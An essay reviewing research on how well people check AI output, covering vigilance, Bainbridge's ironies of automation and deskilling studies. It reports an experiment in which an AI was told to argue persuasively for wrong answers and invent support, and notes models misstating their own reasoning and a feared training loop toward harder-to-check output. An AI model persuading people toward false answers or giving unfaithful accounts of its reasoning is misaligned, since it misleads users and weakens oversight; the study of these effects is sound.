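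Checking also depends on attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of the rare ones to wandering attention. Bainbridge had similarly warned that people can't stay vigilant for long when very little happens.

Checkers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, but they miss fewer errors in total. In 1,000 images with 500 targets, a miss rate of 7 percent means 35 misses, while in 1,000 images with 10 targets, a miss rate of 30 percent means 3.

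These experiments can't show how many errors a lawyer will miss in a memo, because a person searching a suitcase scan for a knife knows roughly what a knife looks like, while the lawyer may not know what kind of error to look for. But a lawyer who has checked fifty good memos in a row may well want stronger evidence before rejecting the next one.

In earlier studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, telling people after each image whether they were right tended to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. They were nearly always told that there had been nothing to find, so they stopped expecting to find anything.

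### Assistants that are always wrong

Feedback is much more useful when errors are common. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first had people answer 30 two-choice questions, about half of them on physics. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

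Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was one they had answered correctly and confidently, so the AI was arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| AI's first four answers | Unsure, told right answers | Unsure, not told | Confident, told right answers | Confident, not told |
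|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Participants who were told the right answers trusted the AI less if it had always been wrong, but it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without this feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. After four wrong answers in a row, the AI could still talk almost half of the confident participants out of a correct answer.

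Yet these participants had noticed something wrong with individual answers. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with people who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. They resisted about half of the false answers but didn't become more wary of the AI itself.

The instructions had told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. General warnings like this have had weak effects in other studies. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as readily with or without a notice that it could make mistakes. More specific information looks more promising. In another study, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three domains.

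An ordinary assistant's mistakes would probably mislead fewer people than the AI in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because the researchers had told that AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. Its arguments had a large effect. In the third experiment, conversations changed 42 percent of participants' answers, while a message that only stated the AI's answer changed 17 percent.

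### The case against "always verify"

Universities and employers often tell people to check everything AI produces. In *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, published in June 2026, Michael Rowe argues that this advice will become self-defeating as models improve. He thinks teachers hope the advice will both teach students how to check and lead them to discover for themselves that AI is unreliable.

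Students have to catch errors to learn that a model's output needs checking. Catching them was easy when models often made crude mistakes, but better models make rarer, more plausible mistakes, concentrated in areas where checking was always hardest. A student who checks an answer and finds nothing wrong trusts the model a little more, even if the answer contained an error. Checking also takes effort and brings no visible reward, and people tend to abandon unrewarded habits, which psychologists call *extinction*. Rowe concludes that telling students to verify everything gradually destroys their willingness to check at all.

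Suppose a model gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and a student catches half of those errors, or 10 per 100 answers. A newer model gets only 2 in 100 wrong, but its errors are subtler, and the student catches just a fifth of them, or one per 250 answers. Some extra trust is justified, because the newer model makes a tenth as many errors. But the student sees only a twenty-fifth as many, so their trust is likely to grow faster than the model's reliability.

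Jones and colleagues' results support part of Rowe's argument, since people who never learned the right answers didn't learn to distrust an AI that was always wrong. Their trust was high from the start and didn't clearly grow with experience. But five conversations are too few to show whether the habit of checking fades, and Rowe offers no experimental evidence that it does.

Rowe still wants schools to teach verification. He would teach students to distinguish claims they can check from claims they can only accept by trusting the source, and have them practise checking where the result is clear.

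### Checking by stakes

The best reply to Rowe is that sensible people don't check every output. Stein worries that people check too little, but accepts that skipping some checks isn't irrational, given how long they can take. A person can check only the outputs where a mistake would have serious consequences.

The law firm's memos show how much this can save. As before, 2 percent of them contain a serious error, a check costs $40, and the lawyer catches 80 percent of the errors. A missed error still causes an average loss of $5,000, but now suppose the average is $17,000 for high-stakes memos, which make up a quarter of the total, and $1,000 for routine ones. Checking a high-stakes memo prevents an average loss of $272, while checking a routine one prevents only $16, less than the check costs.

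| Average cost per memo | Check none | Check all | Check high-stakes memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | $0 | $40 | $10 |
| Errors that get through | $100 | $20 | $32 |
| Total | $100 | $60 | $42 |

Some evidence suggests that people do check this way. According to Microsoft Research, Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that people evaluate AI's work more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. The results of the film experiments are consistent with this, although AI users playing for money still got fewer questions right than people without AI. In visual search, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. High stakes may therefore make a lawyer check more carefully without fully overcoming the expectation that the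 memo is fine.

Selective checking also depends on recognizing which outputs are high-stakes. In the example, it becomes more expensive than checking everything if the lawyer mistakes 8 of every 25 high-stakes memos for routine ones. The stakes are often obvious, since a lawyer can know that a memo will end up in court without knowing whether it is right. But a summary of a landlord's letter can look routine because it leaves out the deadline for replying.

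Knowing the stakes gives a junior lawyer a reason to pass a difficult memo to the partner, even if they lack the skill to check it. But they first have to realize they don't know enough to judge it themselves. In the film experiments, access to AI made people far less likely to admit they didn't know.

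## Bainbridge's ironies of automation

By the early 1980s, computers were taking over the control of power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, and operators who had once run them by hand now supervised the computers. In 1983, Bainbridge argued that supervising a process depends on skills and knowledge people gain by controlling it, so automating the control makes the supervision harder. She called the resulting problems "ironies" because the outcome was the opposite of what one would expect.

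Investigators had found that operators' errors contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and when Bainbridge wrote, many managers, designers and regulators were calling for people to be removed from such systems. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) counts Bainbridge's paper among those that explained why removing them could make matters worse. By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited Bainbridge's paper.

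### What designers leave to people

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. Designers also make mistakes, which can cause major problems once the plant is running. And operators still have to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting.

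Operators have to monitor the automatic system and, when it isn't working properly, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge discusses taking over first, because the skills it requires also matter for monitoring.

### Taking over with faded skills

According to studies Bainbridge cites, an experienced operator raising a plant's output by hand makes few adjustments and the output rises smoothly to the new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without practice, so after years of watching a computer run the plant, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". If the output starts to swing, such an operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was wrong. They are also likely to be taking over because something has already failed, which demands more skill than normal operation.

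Finding the fault requires knowing how the process behaves. People struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use, like a school subject they haven't thought about since the exam. Bainbridge added that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it works. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand or remember much of it. She reported "some concern" that the people supervising automated plants at the time were "riding on their skills" from when they had controlled the plants by hand. Later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

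An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer hasn't had time to do this and must act on very little information. This problem is separate from losing skill, because even an excellent operator just back from holiday would lack the same information, though they could soon catch up.

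Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. Strauch describes an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation and working with it correctly. These accidents show that even trained professionals can fail when they have to step in, but the count leaves out the accidents automation prevented, so it can't show whether automation made flying more dangerous overall.

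### An impossible task

Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded from this that an automatic alarm has to monitor the machine, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

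Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it controls the plant better than a person can, and then asks a person to check that it is working well, which she called "an impossible task". The computer can weigh more factors, more quickly and by more precise criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

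### The final irony

Operators get practice at thinking about the process by dealing with alarms. If a plant runs for years without trouble, its operators get almost no practice, yet they still have to handle the rare emergency. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. The training is hard to design, since a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems, because written procedures can't cover every case.

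Endsley describes a similar pattern, which she calls the "automation conundrum". The more reliable automation is, and the more work it does, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what is happening and be able to take over.

### From control rooms to language models

Several researchers have applied these ideas to AI. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) compares decades of research on automation with studies of people, mainly programmers, using AI tools. The paper is about lost productivity, so much of its evidence concerns how hard checking is rather than whether people become worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that people do become worse at checking.

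Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, adds five ironies specific to AI. The first, that AI still isn't very intelligent, is based on the ChatGPT of 2023 and is out of date for many tasks. According to the other four, as AI improves, people find it harder to understand, to compensate for its weaknesses and to recognize its limits and biases, and as it communicates more naturally, they find it harder to judge how much to trust it.

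A person checking a language model's text is in a different position from Bainbridge's operators, though, and some of the differences help the checker.

| | Operator of an automated plant | Person checking a model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Rare | Routine on many tasks |
| Time to respond | Sometimes seconds | Often hours or days |
| Warning of an error | Usually an alarm | Often none |
| Skill at the outset | Learned in manual work, for the first generation | Sometimes none |

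### Routine errors instead of rare faults

Premise 1, that the output errs often enough to need checking, is easier to establish for language models than for a well-run plant. The University of Waterloo's *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* (2026) reports on tests of structured outputs, which must follow a set format. People who use such tools see errors much sooner than the operators of a well-run plant, who may wait years for one.

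Frequent errors could even keep a checker in practice, as frequent alarms do for an operator. But an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a lawyer who approves a memo that overlooks the controlling case gets no such signal and may learn nothing from the mistake. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who weren't told the right answers didn't become warier of an AI that was always wrong.

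Frequent errors don't guarantee good monitoring either. Simkute and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers used unreliable automation to judge whether aircraft were on conflicting courses. The controllers couldn't monitor it effectively and detected conflicts better without it. Where models are nearly always right, as on many textbook exercises, checkers face Bainbridge's original problem of staying alert for errors they hardly ever see.

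### Checking without a clock

Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. This favors people who check text. A lawyer unsure about a memo can reread the lease, ask a colleague or return to the memo the next morning, while an operator may have only seconds to prevent an accident. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series on Bainbridge's paper, advises readers to consider how strict their own time limits are before applying her conclusions. It also warns that people probably have to make rushed decisions more often than we think.

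Programmers usually check an agent's work afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used AI agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. They often gave it small tasks and reviewed the results, which may be why they saw little need to watch.

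The amount of output can itself create time pressure. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer who went from changing a few hundred lines of code a week to changing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. If a careful reviewer reads 500 lines an hour, 300 lines take 36 minutes and 15,000 take 30 hours. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human checkers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

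Time pressure also returns when an agent can take actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or spending money. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to oversee such agents while they work, because reviewing the result would be too late. In practice, people often approve one action after another until they stop paying attention, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without reading the numbers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned to save their attention for actions that look wrong, in which case they would miss mistakes that look normal.

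### What the checker needs to know

Premise 2, that checking takes expertise, covers both kinds of knowledge that Bainbridge's operators needed. A lawyer who only reviews a memo may know as much law as the one who drafted it, but not the details of the client's situation that the drafter learned while writing. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study who wanted to make a very small change to an agent's code, something like a font size, spent quite a while working out how the code was organized. Simkute and colleagues describe programmers who struggled to fix AI-written code because they had no intuition about where the fault might be.

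Unlike an operator in an emergency, these programmers could stop and study the code, but doing so used up some of the time the AI saved them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their advantage.

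Bainbridge's "impossible task" applies only when the machine has better judgement than its supervisor and the supervisor can't check its results in some easier way. Many lawyers use a model to save time on memos they could write themselves, so they have a basis for overruling it. A check that takes limited work, such as multiplying the proposed factors of a number, can also work even when the model is far more capable than the supervisor.

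Bainbridge's argument is much stronger for open-ended decisions in which the AI is better than the person. Margondai and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Most of the experiments used systems simpler than today's language models, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But the results suggest that people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when they shouldn't, as her argument would predict.

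### Skills lost and skills never learned

Bainbridge wrote about operators whose skills had faded and about successors who would never acquire them. Both concerns apply to premise 3, that relying on the tool erodes expertise or stops it from forming. In a law firm, the partner is like the operator who once controlled the plant by hand, and the junior lawyer is like the next generation of operators.

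Bainbridge's clearest example was a physical skill, the timing and size of an operator's adjustments. Gan and Gan cite research that found people lose unused cognitive skills faster than physical ones. If that is also true of judging a legal argument, the partner's skill may fade faster than the operator's did.

A plant doesn't normally put someone in charge who knows nothing about it, but anyone can ask a chatbot about a lease. A tenant who has never studied law has no legal skill to lose and probably wouldn't have acquired any without the chatbot, so if the tenant can't check the answer, the chatbot didn't cause that. The junior lawyer, by contrast, would have learned by drafting memos if the model hadn't been there.

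Bainbridge also wondered whether operators might learn little about a plant from a display that took no effort to understand, since people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means. A chatbot's clear explanation could have the same drawback, depending on what the person does with it. A student who uses the explanation to solve the next problem alone may learn more than one who struggles with a bad textbook.

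Missing knowledge of a particular piece of work is easily mistaken for lost skill. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Someone can lose track of a program because an agent wrote much of it and still be as good a programmer as ever. The developers who struggled with unfamiliar code may likewise have lost no skill. Their difficulties show that checking becomes harder, but premise 3 needs evidence that people become worse at it. Researchers have looked for such losses in pilots and doctors, and Margondai and colleagues regard the evidence on generative AI as early and limited.

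Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to AI agents, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize as a complex plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise. The argument applies less to a chatbot that drafts a memo and then waits, and it doesn't show that agents or chatbots reduce people's skill.

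### Why automatic systems should fail obviously

Premise 4, that nothing can replace the human checker, often did not hold in Bainbridge's plants. If engineers know what temperature a vessel should have at each stage, a computer can sound an alarm when the temperature is wrong. Tests do a similar job for some faults in code. Nobody can set such an alarm for a memo that misses the best argument, because there is no list of correct arguments to compare it with.

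An automatic system in a plant can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank needs 60 litres of water a minute to stay full, and the supply valve can deliver up to 100. The tank springs a leak that grows by 5 litres a minute every hour. The computer keeps opening the valve further, so the level stays steady for eight hours. Then the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. An operator who had been turning the valve by hand would probably have wondered hours earlier why the tank needed so much water.

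Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a supervisor may not notice a machine's gradual decline until it is too late. She therefore warned against designing computers to get worse gradually. Engineers had counted this ability among people's advantages over machines, since a tired person can slow down and still do useful work.

Fluent text breaks this rule because a model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Endsley points out that people usually judge information by cues such as its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. A smooth answer in ordinary language can hide all of these. It can also mix accurate and inaccurate statements without showing which are which. Simkute and colleagues cite a study of law exams in which answers written with AI were more likely to miss hidden issues.

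Some model failures are obvious, such as when code crashes or a chatbot declines to answer a question it would otherwise get wrong. Crashes and refusals don't reveal omissions, though.

Bainbridge also suggested that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach those decisions by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. A language model can describe its reasoning step by step, but the description may not match what it did. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10 percent of the time and sounded so confident that "you don't get to know".

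Training could make these failures even less obvious. Developers often use people's ratings and approvals to improve their models. Mitchell and colleagues point out that tired users may approve answers because they are fluent and easy to skim, which would train the model to produce more answers like these. Its output would then be harder to check, and users would approve still more of it without looking closely. A 1983 plant computer wouldn't have learned from its operators' inattention. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

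## Whether relying on AI erodes the skill to check it

Bainbridge predicted that people who stop controlling an industrial plant by hand will lose the skills they need to supervise it, but she reported no experiment. Researchers have since tested doctors, pilots and programmers who relied on a tool and then had to work without it. Some did worse than before, some did about as well, and a few did better.

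People who do poorly without the tool may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may just be trying less hard. Only the first two support premise 3. Giving people time and a good reason to look again would help tell these explanations apart, but few studies do this, so it is often unclear which is right.

### Doctors who work without AI after using it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors in Poland. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the AI was available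 on some days but not others. In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the colonoscopies they did without it.

That is a fall of about a fifth. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies. If about half of them took place in each period, the margin of error around the six-point fall runs from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger.

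The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. For example, the patients may have differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination also matters. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found a polyp (adenomas are one kind) of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 percent of patients with symptoms. At those rates, if patients with symptoms replaced surveillance patients amounting to a tenth of the total, detection would fall by almost three points with no change in skill. To explain the full six-point fall, more than 20 percent of all patients would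 have to be replaced in this way.

Reduced effort is a more serious alternative explanation. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggested that regular use of AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor used to having AI mark suspicious spots may search less actively without it, yet still recognize an adenoma as well as before. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in that case, but the doctor would need a reason to concentrate rather than retraining. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or a design open to other explanations.

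Pedersen and colleagues tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. In their trial, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
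| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for which doctor performed each examination, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

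The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge, although doctors could also relearn a skill by practising without AI.

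The Norwegian trial may also have been less likely to find a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which a doctor who had come to rely on AI would probably miss first. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised detection of adenomas up to 5 millimetres from 26.5 to 33.7 percent.

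Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues discuss one by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI didn't decline after their hospital introduced AI. That study lasted three years, though, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than conventionally trained doctors. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

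### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

Pilots have relied on automation for far longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft whose computers handled much of the navigation. All had learned to fly by hand, but only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and other flight aids switched off.

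The pilots' hand-flying skills had lasted well. With these aids off, they left their assigned course only once in 48 assignments on the way to the airport. They did much worse navigating without the computer, and only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. They could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next, and seven were wrong about the position of the point for abandoning the landing.

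Casner and colleagues also tested something close to checking. They secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then introduced faults in the altimeter, the heading indicator and the airspeed readings. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many then failed to follow this up. Five pilots didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones in the cockpit, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

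This is a mixed result for premise 3. The pilots could still notice an error, at least in a simulator, where people probably expect trouble. But many of them lacked the skill or habit of working out which instrument to trust. A lawyer with the same weakness would sense that something was wrong with a memo but not look up the case that could settle the matter.

The experiment doesn't show that automation caused the weakness, because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. They point instead to a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and recognize abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. They think pilots may keep their skills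 if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they leave it to work alone. But someone who finds it hard to concentrate would probably do badly in a simulator whatever their habits at work. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than those who didn't.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how accountants at a Finnish IT company discovered, after the company replaced their software, that they had lost some of their expertise. For more than a decade, the company had used a specialized program to keep its accounts of fixed assets, such as equipment. In 2015 it switched to a general accounting system that didn't automate this work, so staff had to calculate depreciation, the fall in an asset's value over time, in spreadsheets. They had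 to relearn complex procedures and thought mistakes were likely. According to Scientific American, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

This is clearer evidence of lost skill than the Polish study, because the accountants had every reason to try. But it rests on 18 interviews, most of them at the company, and only two of the people interviewed in the first round worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after the change. The company replaced its general accounting system at the same time, so some of the trouble may have come from learning new software. And although the accountants had forgotten how to do the work, they may still have been able to tell when the program had got it wrong.

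### Programmers who learn with AI

The doctors, pilots and accountants had all learned their skills before they relied on a tool. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. All then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

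The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while the others averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred experiments. The AI group finished slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, so the experiment is more relevant to checking than a test of memory would be. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result is more tentative than the overall gap. They plausibly attribute it to the errors people had to fix during the tasks. A typical programmer without AI ran into three, while a typical AI user ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding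 how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz later tested.

Screen recordings showed that people in the AI group used it in very different ways.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
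| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked about concepts or wanted explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. The four who handed their debugging to the AI scored lowest and saved no time. Debugging is the work that premise 3 is about. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked good questions may have already been better or more interested learners. If so, telling everyone to ask such questions would help less than the table suggests.

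The experiment measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost an existing one, and it covered about an hour with one library, Trio. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could, and nobody needed Trio for their job. A programmer who expected to use it for years might go back and learn what they had missed. But newer agents that edit code directly would leave people with even less to do than this chatbot did.

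Whether programmers keep the skill to check AI at work depends largely on whether they still encounter and solve errors. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they less often used a debugger to run code one line at a time. They also reviewed less of their colleagues' code and discussed problems with them less. But they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs or in solving hard problems independently. If those reports are accurate, AI has changed how developers practise finding errors more than how much they practise.

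In a related experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The students with the agent built more accurate websites but scored much lower on questions about what their code contained and how it worked.

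With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced websites as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their websites less well. A teacher who graded only the websites wouldn't have seen the difference. But not knowing one program well doesn't make someone a worse programmer, and the same is true of the developers who struggled with unfamiliar AI-written code.

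### Judging news after talking to an AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the skill of checking. The study followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new items alone.

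With the AI's help, participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher. But when they judged the new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the fall came from fake items, which they increasingly accepted as real, while their accuracy on real items barely changed. In the terms used for checkers, their hit rate fell while their false-alarm rate stayed about the same. This means they had become worse at telling fake news from real, at least at that moment, and not just more or less suspicious of everything.

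Accuracy at the start of sessions, before participants talked to the AI, fell less. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. If participants had lost the skill for good, they should have done clearly worse at the start of sessions too. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence on the AI or mental fatigue may explain the sharper fall at the end of sessions. In their abstract, they also warn that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities", but four weeks of data with no clear decline at the start of sessions don't support a claim about the long term.

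The study also had no comparison group that judged the same news without AI. People who were bored by their third session might have become careless by the end of it even without AI. Another 38 people dropped out or failed attention checks, and those who remained may not be typical. The better-supported conclusion is that a month of conversations with an accurate AI didn't teach people to spot fake news themselves.

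### People who learned from AI or kept their gains

Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 participants took tests under supervision so that they couldn't secretly use AI. Those who had access to an AI assistant before the tests scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, and most of the advantage remained a week later. This is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

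In a larger set of trials with 1,222 people in total, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that AI improved people's work while they had it but lowered their later scores without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. In a third experiment, with 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped participants write better essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

What people asked the AI to do may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who used the assistant to write text lost their gains once it was gone. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin's programmers showed the same pattern. The pattern is more credible because three separate research groups found it, but people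 in each study chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons can't rule out that stronger learners ask better questions.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-service workers whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. Workers resolved 15 percent more issues on average with the assistant, as Shen and Tamkin note. Those who had used it kept some of their improvement when it was temporarily unavailable, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. The same kind of learning may not happen in a law firm. A support worker sees whether an answer solves the customer's problem, often within minutes, but a lawyer may not learn for years, if ever, that a memo was wrong.

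Relying on AI doesn't always erode skill in other jobs either. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which people who had used AI to write text such as performance reviews did no better on later tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants doing data science, because their extra technical ability disappeared once they no longer had AI. These people didn't keep what they had gained with AI, which is different from losing skill they already had. A consultant who couldn't write code before or after using AI hasn't lost that skill, but still can't check the AI's code.

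### How closely the studies measure checking

Premise 3 concerns people's ability to find errors in AI output. Most of the research measured something else.

| Study | What people did without AI | How close it is to checking |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Looked for adenomas | Close: they would need this skill to catch what the AI missed |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Looked for larger polyps | Close, for the same reason |
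| Rani and colleagues | Judged whether news was real | Checking, but of news items, not an assistant's answers |
| Casner and colleagues | Flew, navigated and dealt with faulty instruments | Partly checking, but with no earlier scores |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answered a quiz | Partly checking, in the debugging questions |
| Balepur and colleagues | Answered questions about their code | Nearby: understanding one piece of work |
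| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Described work they now did by hand | Nearby: producing the work |

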